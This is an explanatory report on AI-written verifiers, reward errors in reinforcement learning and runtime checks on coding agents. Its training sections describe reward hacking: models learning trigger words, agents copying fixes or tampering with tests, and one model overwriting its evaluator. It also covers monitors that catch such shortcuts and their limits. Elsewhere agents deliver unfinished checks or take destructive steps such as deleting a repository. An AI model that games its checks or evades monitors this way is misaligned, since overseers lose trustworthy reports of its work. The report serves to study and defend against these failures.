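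More review will not settle every disagreement. Suppose the booking agent cancels the right booking but does not mention that the refund will take ten days. Two managers understand what happened, but one calls it a success and the other a failure. The company has to make a rule about whether the agent must mention the delay, add it to the task's requirements, and relabel the affected runs. If the managers can't agree on a rule, the auditors should report the error rates with and without such cases, and the verifier should pass these cases to an employee at runtime.

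## Benchmark tests: verifiers written by AI agents

People designed most of the verifiers described so far, and it often took a lot of work. That much work is impractical for a company whose agents handle thousands of different tasks, so it might ask another agent to write the verifiers. Two papers from late 2026 measured how well agents do this. Yin and colleagues published the benchmark VerifierBench in October, and Zhang and colleagues published Veritas, a harness for writing verifiers, in November. The papers share three authors (Jianing Yin, Ziyi Chen and Daoan Zhang), so their findings are not fully independent evidence.

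### Finding one solution and recognising them all

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a June booking, and an agent has to write a verifier for this request. It gets the same request, tools and current database as an agent doing the task, but no reference solution and none of the attempts that the verifier will judge. The program it writes has to accept every valid way of doing the task and reject everything else.

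An agent doing the task needs only one approach that works, but the agent writing the verifier has to allow for several. The first agent might read the fare rules first, cancel immediately or retry after an error, and the second has to decide which of these differences matter. The verifier will reject correct work if it includes a condition that isn't in the task, and accept wrong work if it omits one that is.

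A coding agent normally finds its mistakes by running tests, but here it has no candidates or labels to test against. It can invent some, but these will reflect the same reading of the task as the verifier. The verifier may also receive evidence that differs from what the agent saw while writing it. Some requirements are also missing from the task description, such as a company policy that requires the customer's confirmation before a refund.

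### Scores on VerifierBench

VerifierBench consists of the 222 tasks and 4,993 test cases that passed the Verifier4Verifier audit. Nineteen models each wrote one verifier per task in the same harness, Pi, with up to 90 minutes for each. The researchers then ran the verifiers on the hidden test cases and calculated

score = TPR + TNR − 100

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the percentage of wrong candidates that the verifier rejects. If a verifier always returns a verdict, TNR is 100 minus the FPR, and the score is Youden's index multiplied by 100. A missing verdict counts as an error, so a verifier that often crashes can score below zero.

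The scores ranged from 10.6 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini to 62.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Every model was better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. TNR ranged from 79.2% to 96.3%, and TPR only from 21.1% to 70.2%. The type of task made a large difference:

| What the verifier checks | Tasks | Average TPR | Average TNR | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
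| State of the environment | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code changes | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

Tool-call tasks are probably easiest because the request largely determines which functions the agent should call and with what arguments. State tasks, which include customer service for an airline, a shop and a bank, can be completed in more ways, and every model's verifiers accepted less than half of the correct work on them. The three groups of tasks also come from different benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap.

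Resistance to deception alone is a poor measure of a verifier's quality. On the code tasks, 17 of the 19 models wrote verifiers that accepted none of the deceptive candidates, but those models' scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9. One of the 17, GPT-5.1, wrote verifiers that accepted no correct patches either.

The harness also affected the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 in Pi to 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest score of all, while GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 in Pi to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. These comparisons are rough because the harnesses used different reasoning settings and each model wrote its verifiers only once. In a separate test on GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort changed the overall score by less than 1.5 points in either direction. It also made the agent use up its 20 permitted runs in the task environment on 77 of 127 tasks in Pi, instead of 4. On 30 of the 32 airline, shop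 and bank tasks from τ²-bench, the agent had used all 20 runs before it wrote the first version of the verifier.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Most verifiers accept either nearly all correct work or none of it, so an average TPR of around 65% does not mean that a typical verifier rejects about a third of correct work. In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task, correct or wrong.

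The split shows up in a separate batch of 222 verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote in Pi with low reasoning effort. Of these, 123 accepted every correct test case, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. All but one of those 76 also rejected every wrong case. The batch had a TPR of 64% and an FPR of 5%. Without the 75 verifiers that rejected everything, the TPR would be about 97% and the FPR about 8%, both slightly better than in the running example.

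The split limits how much a harness can gain by retrying until the verifier accepts. If an agent were right 30% of the time on every task and every verifier had a TPR of 64% and an FPR of 5%, ten tries would produce an accepted result on 92% of tasks. With this batch, the figure would be about 65%, because the verifiers for a third of the tasks never accept anything. Precision would be about 85% in both cases, since those verifiers add neither correct nor incorrect results to the accepted total.

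Testing a verifier on one known correct solution, such as the hand-made fix in the build procedure for code, is enough to catch a verifier that rejects everything. The agents in VerifierBench had no such solution, and many never came up with one that passed.

### A permitted query left off a list

In one of the benchmark's banking tasks, an agent has to submit a card application for a customer and record the reason for a closure. GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a verifier for this task. To catch unrelated changes to the bank's records, the verifier rejects any run that uses a tool outside a permitted list. GPT-6 Astra left a read-only query for the customer's past disputes off the list, although the query was among the tools it had been shown. All nine correct test cases use this query, so the verifier rejected all nine as containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" before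 checking whether the application existed.

GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the verifier on a correct run of its own, but the test failed because the agent had no runs left in the environment. Even a successful test would have missed the mistake, because that run didn't include the query either. In its final message, the agent acknowledged that it had not finished checking whether correct work passed, but it delivered the verifier anyway. A state check wouldn't have needed the list, because a query that only reads records doesn't change the state.

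Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 verifiers, from 12 tasks, to conditions that the tasks do not contain. For eight of them, including the one for the bank card, the agent never saw a complete correct run pass. For the other eight, the agent's tests passed but used only solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. For example, the verifier for a task from the Django web framework rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The agent's test patch changed a different file, `query.py`, and passed. The reference fix changes an ordinary source file named `__init__.py`, so the verifier rejected all four correct patches. Another verifier for the same task, written by the same model, had no such rule and correctly judged all four correct patches and all ten wrong ones.

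The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each kind is. They suggest tracing every condition back to the task and then testing a solution that differs in some permitted way, though they did not measure whether this helps.

Agents may also write better verifiers if they do the task first. In one shop task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of earbuds. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code carried out the exchange and recorded the resulting state, and its verifier judged all 17 test cases correctly. The same model in Pi never ran an exchange successfully. It wrote down one that it expected to work, and its verifier rejected every test case.

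### Evidence, rules and principles in Veritas

Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, to prevent mistakes like these.

The *evidence header* lists exactly the evidence the verifier will receive. If the database can settle a requirement, the conversation may not override the database. If nothing on the list can settle a requirement, the agent writing the verifier should leave that requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test. In one banking task, the agent under test had to verify a customer's identity. The verifier from plain OpenCode accepted a run with no identity check recorded in the database, because the customer had mentioned her date of birth in the conversation. The verifier from Veritas required the database record and rejected the run.

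The *rule library* holds 19,603 rules that tasks tend to leave unstated, mostly about finance and law. The agent searches it and uses only the rules that fit. For example, a silver member of an airline's loyalty scheme wanted her full free baggage allowance on a basic economy ticket. Plain Claude Code looked through existing basic economy bookings, found none with bags and wrote a verifier that required zero bags. That verifier rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the Veritas additions, Claude Code found a rule that silver members get two free bags in economy and correctly guessed that basic economy allows one fewer.

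The *authoring principles* are nine short instructions. They require the agent to judge outcomes instead of implementation details, reject mere claims of success, use the loosest comparison that still separates correct from wrong work, and always deliver a verifier that loads.

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary harnesses, all running the model GLM-5.2. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with official verdicts that had passed their certification gates, and counted a missing verdict as an error.

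| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of the seven | Worst of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 (Claude Code) | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 (Pi) | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 (Codex) | −0.04 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 (OpenCode) | −0.20 |

The last two rows, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science (a set of scientific computing tasks), are the fairest test because the researchers added them only after they had fixed the design of Veritas. They developed Veritas on the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks that they scored, though they kept further tasks from each in reserve.

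Veritas leads the best ordinary harness by 0.03 to 0.08. Repeated runs of the same setup on τ²-bench differed by 0.04 and 0.08, so any one of these leads could be noise, though Veritas came first on all four benchmarks. The differences among the ordinary harnesses are much too large to be noise. Some ordinary harnesses often failed to produce a working verifier. On Terminal-Bench, for example, Pi's verifiers returned no verdict for 67 of 189 candidates. Veritas's advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6-sol, the vendor's harness, Codex, did better on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

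On τ²-bench, removing the authoring principles lowered kappa the most, from 0.79 to 0.25, which is below plain OpenCode's 0.56. The agent still had the evidence header and the rules, but it used them to write more conditions, and the verifiers rejected more correct work. Removing the rule library lowered kappa to 0.47. That library suited the benchmark unusually well, because its airline rules came from other τ²-bench tasks and its banking entries came from the titles of τ²-bench policy documents. A company would have to build a similar library from its own policies.

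Even with all three additions, the verifiers were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers rejected 97% of empty attempts but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of the low acceptance rate, since only 7 of the 189 candidates received no verdict.

### An illustrative precision

The best verifiers in VerifierBench's common harness, those of GPT-6 Astra, had a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%, or an FPR of about 5.4%. Putting these rates into the precision formula for an agent that is right 30% of the time gives

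0.3 × 0.674 / (0.3 × 0.674 + 0.7 × 0.054) = 84%

That is better than the running example's 79%, even though these verifiers reject more than three times as much correct work. By task type, the same calculation gives 80% for tool calls, 87% for state tasks and 93% for code. The state verifiers accept only 31% of correct work.

These figures illustrate the formula, and a company's own results could differ because researchers constructed the test cases. Many of the wrong cases are correct solutions with a part removed or a value changed. A real agent may instead misread the task, and the agent that wrote the verifier may have misread it in the same way, especially if both use the same model. If the FPR on real mistakes were twice as high, precision would drop to 73%. Correct solutions may also vary more in real work than in the tests, which could lower the TPR. Of the 1,344 alternatives to the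 reference solutions in the tests, 840 change only formatting or other irrelevant details.

Constructed test cases can make a verifier look more accurate than it is, as a protein task from Terminal-Bench shows. An agent has to work out which positions in six protein sequences have an unnamed feature, and the official test accepts only the exact answer. Two ordinary harnesses produced verifiers that relied on a wrong guess at the answer and so rejected the reference solution. The Veritas verifier for Qwen3.7-Plus checked only that the file had the right format and that every listed position held a cysteine, the amino acid at all the marked positions in the training data. It agreed with the official test on all seven candidates, but the answer file was missing or damaged in each of the six wrong ones. It would have passed a correctly formatted list of the wrong cysteines, which is what a real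 agent would be likely to produce.

### When these verifiers choose training data

Developers want AI-written verifiers largely for training, where they need many tasks and most come without a verifier. False rejections change which examples the model trains on. The next section covers what a model learns from mistaken verdicts.

If a verifier rejects everything, its task contributes no successful examples. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) notes that when this happens to a whole domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. Some types of task are also lost more often than others. Suppose a team collects the same number of correct attempts at each VerifierBench task and keeps only those that GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accept. State tasks would fall from 36% of the attempts to about 17%, while tool-call tasks would rise from 43% to 59%. The model would then get the least practice on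 state tasks, such as cancelling a booking.

Within a task, a verifier with a mistaken condition keeps only the solutions that happen to meet it. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem using programs and tests both written by models. Among the programs that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Passing the programmers' tests doesn't prove a program correct, but the result suggests that the filter was discarding many correct programs. Requiring programs to pass more tests removed hard problems from the data faster than easy ones.

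A broken verifier can make a task look too hard. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, audited tasks from the SWE-Gym collection, whose tests come from human developers. Among the tasks that a small model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping every unsolved task therefore removes many faulty verifiers, along with some tasks that really are hard. It leaves in place the verifiers that reject only some correct fixes, and these reward the model for matching details that aren't in the task description.

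## Training experiments: what a model learns from a flawed verifier

A team can use a verifier's verdicts to train a model directly, as well as to filter training data. In *reinforcement learning*, each verdict acts as a reward. The model attempts a task, the verifier judges the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the accepted ones. This cycle repeats thousands of times, so if the verifier keeps making the same mistake, the model can learn to behave in ways that the mistake rewards.

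### One group of eight attempts

Many teams use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model writes eight patches for the login bug, and two of them are correct. Each patch the verifier accepts gets a reward of 1, and each patch it rejects gets 0. To calculate a patch's *advantage*, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the patch's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Training then makes patches with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

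If every verdict is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct patch then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73. The table also shows what happens if the verifier rejects one correct patch or accepts one wrong patch, such as the one that treats a single space as a valid password.

| Advantage of each patch | All verdicts right | One false acceptance | One false rejection |
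|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Correct, rejected | – | – | −0.38 |
| Wrong, accepted | – | +1.29 | – |
| Wrong, rejected | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

After the false acceptance, training reinforces the faulty patch as strongly as the two correct ones. The false rejection makes one correct patch slightly less likely but gives the other a larger advantage than before.

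If all eight verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A verifier that rejects every attempt therefore wastes training time but doesn't reinforce bad behavior. The worst groups are those in which the verifier accepts only wrong attempts. With the running example's verifier and independent errors, these make up about 5% of the groups that contain an accepted attempt when the model is right 30% of the time, and 56% when it is right only 5% of the time. The verifier is still more likely to accept a correct attempt than a wrong one, so over many groups the model can improve even on hard tasks.

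### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Whether the model improves depends on Youden's index, J, as Rad, Filom and colleagues show in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). As before, let t be the TPR, f the FPR and p the share of attempts that the model gets right. Let a be the share that the verifier accepts, and s the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(a(1 − a)). In a large group, a correct attempt has an average advantage of (t − a)/s, and a wrong one has (f − a)/s. The difference between them is

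(t − f)/s = J/s

Because GRPO subtracts the group average, a lenient verifier can still teach the right lesson, as long as it accepts correct work more often than wrong work. In the researchers' simplest model, p changes at a rate proportional to

(J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p rises towards 100%. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, p falls towards zero. Errors that leave J above zero therefore affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which is what the researchers mean by "rate, not fate". With the running example's verifier, the 30% agent would at first learn nearly 80% as fast as with a perfect one. The formula also implies that learning is slow on tasks the model almost always or almost never gets right, and cannot start on a task the model never solves.

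To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python tasks in groups of eight. They randomly flipped test verdicts to produce chosen error rates and averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate tasks on its first try.

| Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | J | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
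| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. The experiment does not show whether the runs with errors would eventually reach the same level as the runs without errors, because they were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps.

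At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to their analysis of late training, but in that analysis the model's remaining errors disappear faster when the verifier makes no false rejections, which would make false rejections more harmful. Early training explains the result better. If the model is right 13% of the time and the verifier's only errors are false rejections, accepted attempts are rare and each one gets a large advantage. For groups of eight attempts, the same theory predicts that the model will at first learn about 25% faster than if the only errors were false acceptances. The order reverses once the model is right more than half the time, so when errors are random, false acceptances do not necessarily do more damage.

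*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also finds limits to the theory. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Many teams also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. With this penalty, Rad and colleagues' equations give a final success rate that depends on J, so longer training cannot make up for a poor verifier.

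### Errors that a model can learn

The errors in these experiments were random, so nothing the model did could make them more or less likely. Real verifiers also make *systematic* errors, which depend on some feature of the task or the attempt. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested such errors by training two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimal numbers. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could introduce one flaw at a time. With the flawless checker, training raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

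One flawed verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but it stopped improving early because the verifier now accepted almost everything. Another verifier accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write Python code, which it could not run, and to make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64% with the "Certainly" flaw, 0.6% with the "python" flaw, and 86% with neither.

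Neither verifier ever rejected a correct answer, so J was never negative. The theory does not predict the collapse because it treats all wrong attempts alike, whereas a model can learn an approach that the verifier always rewards. At the start of training, ordinary reasoning was rewarded about 20% of the time, while an answer with Python code was rewarded every time. Training therefore reinforced the use of code, although it led to wrong answers.

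The researchers measure this danger with a flaw's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given to all outputs containing the feature, such as the word "python". Features that were common at the start led to collapse if this average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare features with a negative average tended to die out.

A verifier with a lower error rate at the start of training can still produce a worse model. When one verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, training levelled off. A version that accepted near misses on only one side let through fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because they had learned to aim too high or too low.

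Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that kept the language detector from recognizing its answers as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but their answers would not suit a user who wanted plain English.

### Test suites with natural gaps

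Those researchers planted the flaws themselves, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied flaws already present in a real set of tests. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 MBPP programming tasks, changing only the tests used for rewards. One copy got its rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from the extra tests in an extended version of MBPP, about 105 per task. Zhang ran this comparison five times, training for 400 steps each time, and then repeated the experiment with two other model families.

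Zhang *preregistered* the study, writing down the main questions and analyses before collecting the data. The first question was whether training on the weaker tests would lower a model's score on new tasks by as much as 1.5 percentage points. On 292 new tasks, the first family scored 0.2 points lower when trained on the weaker tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the drop, and the other two families also stayed within the 1.5-point margin. The weaker tests raised the first family's reward during training by 8.4 points, so the training reward greatly overstated the model's improvement.

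The models did not exploit the gaps more as training went on. Among rewarded programs, the share that failed the extra tests stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. The share also did not grow in new 800-step runs with two of the families, though the test on Llama would probably have missed a rise of four points.

Some programs that failed the extra tests were not wrong. In an exploratory analysis outside the main preregistered comparison, Zhang classified all 2,821 programs from the first family that failed these tests. At first, 69% appeared to have real bugs. That figure fell to 48% as Zhang found more cases in which the extra tests were at fault, an input broke the task's rules, or the program only ran out of time.

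| Model | Share of wrongly rewarded programs with real bugs | Groups in which every accepted program failed the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 48% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 45% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 13.9% |

The last column counts only groups with at least one accepted program. In those groups, training reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests, and many of them had real bugs, but the bugs did not spread. Zhang found that the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and that the 55 buggy programs in the largest cluster were all different. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors rather than taught new ones. Also, a trick that exploits a gap in one task's tests does not work on other tasks, whereas "python" worked on all of them. However, the models were small and the tasks were short, and a larger model might learn to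 look for gaps.

### Errors that cluster within a group

GRPO compares attempts at a single task, and a verifier may make the same mistake on several of them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group. The eight verdicts are therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones, by the earlier formula for the effective number of judges.

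The correlation was high for answers with fractions or square roots and close to zero for answers with units or percent signs. A verifier that misreads fractions may reject eight correct answers at once when the answer to a problem is a fraction. The model then learns nothing from that problem, however often it comes up.

Part of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems, which Xin did not separate from the form of the answer. The study also covers only rule-based mathematics checkers. But if a team's verifier behaves similarly, the team can estimate the verifier's error rates from 800 attempts in 100 groups only as precisely as it could from 170 independent attempts.

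### Reconciling the results

The experiments studied different kinds of verifier error, which is why they seem to disagree about how much errors matter. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome of training depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and repeat what triggers the errors.

| Error | Example | What the model can learn | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
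| Random | A verdict flipped by chance | Nothing | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final level |
| Systematic false rejection | The verifier rejects one answer format | To avoid the format | Delay |
| False acceptance limited to one task | A gap in that task's tests | At most a trick for that task | Higher training reward, little effect on other tasks so far |
| False acceptance across many tasks | The verifier accepts any answer with a certain word | To trigger it every time | Plateau or collapse |

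J is still useful for detecting a verifier too poor to train with. But J measured before training describes the verifier only on the attempts the model was making then. If the model learns to trigger a false acceptance on every attempt, the FPR rises to nearly 100% and J falls to nearly zero, even though the verifier is unchanged.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. Agents that use tools have more ways to influence a verdict than models that only write an answer.

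### Coding agents that exploit their tests

A coding agent can look up the original fix online or in the project's history, or edit the tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how a coding agent hacked its reward during training on tasks from GitHub.

The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. This kept most shortcuts from raising the pass rate. For example, attempts in which the agent tampered with tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But attempts in which it found a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time. These made up only 4% of attempts, though training could make them more common.

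The team therefore added a monitor, which examined each trajectory for suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, and reduced the reward when it found any. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked through recent trajectories for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
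|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A team that looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the agent that cheated more. In the run without the monitor, that rate could keep rising while the share of passes achieved without cheating fell.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the same monitor was used both in training and to judge which passes were clean. An agent that learned a shortcut the monitor doesn't detect would get full credit. Having people or a separate monitor examine a sample of the 60.5% would help settle this.

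Language-model judges have their own weaknesses. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, judges that looked at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models wrote longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser avoided this problem, and the models it trained also scored higher on test tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers that opened like a piece of reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

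### Must verifiers change as models improve?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed verifier can guide a model indefinitely. According to the paper, a verifier checks only an approximation of what people want, and training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier accepts. A stronger model finds more outputs that the verifier accepts but people don't want. Developers must therefore keep improving the verifier along with the model.

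The replays support part of this argument, because verifiers accepted more of the mistakes made by stronger models. Repairs also tend to be incomplete. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers retrained judges to reject the tricks they had found. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances, but a new search found tricks that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

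The Qwen team's experiment gives limited support for the argument because it compared an updated monitor with no monitor. It shows that monitoring helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the updates. Measuring that would also require training an agent with a monitor that stayed the same throughout. In Zhang's experiments, small models did not increasingly exploit a fixed set of tests over 800 steps, which is evidence against the argument for such models. The need for new verifiers probably also depends on the task. A stronger model can find little to exploit in a proof checker that has the right theorem statement, but a lot in a judge of web design.

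Changing a verifier can also make it worse. The Qwen team wrote five successive sets of instructions for an AI evaluator of whole software projects. Its accuracy at picking the best of up to four versions of a project rose from 58% with the first set to 67% with the fourth, then fell to 60% with the fifth, which added more detailed rules. Even the improved evaluator was of limited use as a filter. A model trained on 9,139 examples the evaluator approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of random examples. But a model trained for longer on all 19,050 examples, good and bad, scored 24.8.

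### Checks before and during training

Before training, a team can have the model make 16 attempts at each task and grade them with both the planned verifier and a stronger check. In Zhang's study, this predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward programs that failed the extra tests, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 in the three families. These wrong rewards were concentrated in a few tasks, and repairing the tests for the worst 18 would remove about half of them. The team should also calculate J for each type of task, because the verifier can be useless on one type even when the average is good. If J is zero or negative for a type, more training will not help.

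The next step is to look for a word, a format, an unusual length or any other feature that wrongly accepted attempts at different tasks share. For each feature, the team can compare how often attempts with and without it are really correct. A feature is most dangerous if it is already common and most attempts that have it are wrong. The team should also give the verifier an empty answer and one that says only "Thought Process:", since judges have wrongly accepted both.

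During training, the team needs tasks that the model never trains on, graded by a separate verifier whose verdicts never become rewards. *SpecBench* (2026) suggests how to build such tests for programs. The agent can see tests of individual features, such as three kinds of database query, while hidden tests combine those features in a single query. A program fitted to the visible tests is likely to fail the hidden ones, and the gap between the two pass rates measures this overfitting.

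Comparing the training reward with the separate score helps to identify the problem:

| Training reward | Score on separate tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model is learning |
| Much higher than the score | Rises | Gaps in the tests of particular tasks |
| Quickly nears its maximum | Levels off early | The model has learned a harmless trigger |
| Rises | Falls | The model has learned a harmful shortcut |
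| Stays flat | Stays flat | J is near zero, or the tasks are too hard |

The team has to keep checking until training ends. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. After its early attempts failed, it tried less often, but later it tried again and succeeded. By the end, it was hacking the evaluator 99.9% of the time and solving only 1.2% of the tasks.

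If the separate score stalls or falls, the team can use a trusted verifier for some of the training steps. In the arithmetic experiments, when a trusted verifier was used every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using one every two steps. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so the team still has to fix the flaw in the original verifier.

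## Runtime experiments: checking an agent while it works

A verifier's mistakes build up in the model during training, but at runtime the model stays the same and each verdict affects only the current task. The harness can respond to a verdict by interrupting the agent, sending its work back or using a different attempt. But an interruption can spoil a run that was going well, so researchers testing runtime checks have to count the tasks the checks ruin as well as the tasks they rescue.

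### Seventeen ways to add a check

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent's harness. The designs fall into four kinds:

- *Initial instructions* tell the agent at the start to run its finished work, inspect the output and fix any defects.
- *Reminders* arrive during the work, for example after the agent edits a file.
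- *Completion gates* reopen the job when the agent tries to finish. Some ask it to run checks, and others reject the work outright and tell it to continue.
- *Independent review* gives the work to a second model, the critic, which starts with a fresh context. In two of the four designs, the critic also receives the agent's trajectory. It can run its own tests but cannot change the work. It reports its findings, and the agent makes the repairs.

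The researchers tried these designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average change in solve rate, in percentage points, and the cost relative to the same agents without the check.

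| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gates (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× if they reject | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× if they reject |
| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

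Reminding agents to check their work can save at least as much work as it adds. In the researchers' runs, agents made a recognisable check between one edit and the next only 6% to 14% of the time. With reminders, they wrote 14% to 25% less text on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because they found errors before building on them.

These averages combine very different results from different models. A single automated message asking the agent to run and check its work raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 12 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. The review design with the best Terminal-Bench average changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by between −3.4 and +16.1 points. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 100 attempts, so differences of several points may be due to chance. A team should still test a check on its own model before adopting it.

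Checking can also cause a failure. In a task called git-multibranch, the agent sets up a code repository that deploys its contents automatically. Qwen3.7-Max passed without added instructions. When told to verify its work, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the small program that triggered deployment. It rebuilt the repository but failed the task. Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the same task after a completion gate prompted it to run deployment tests, because it left its test content on the live branches. Running such tests on a copy would avoid both accidents.

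### What a separate critic adds

The critic helped most when it found a concrete case that the agent had not tried. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for dates in log files, tested it and reported that the task was done. The critic tried a line with the date before the IP address, which the pattern missed, and the agent fixed the pattern. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a COBOL program in Python. The critic tested a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python program printed a minus sign where the COBOL record format has none. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the task.

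An agent can sometimes find such faults on its own. In a different run, a completion gate led MiniMax-M2.5 to find the same mistake about the order of dates and IP addresses. On SWE-bench Verified, the best gate gained 6.2 points and the best critic review gained 6.6, which is no real difference. But the gate raised costs by about half, and the review raised them by at most 4%. The main reason to use a critic on those tasks is therefore its lower cost. On Terminal-Bench, the critic also had the larger gain.

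The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output costs less than a quarter as much as Qwen3.7-Max's. None of the seven agents used Qwen3.7-Plus, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a fresh look from the benefit of a different model. Showing the critic the agent's whole trajectory raised the critic's costs by 29% to 43% and did not consistently improve results. In blind comparisons on 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters preferred the results produced when the critic saw only the task and the changes.

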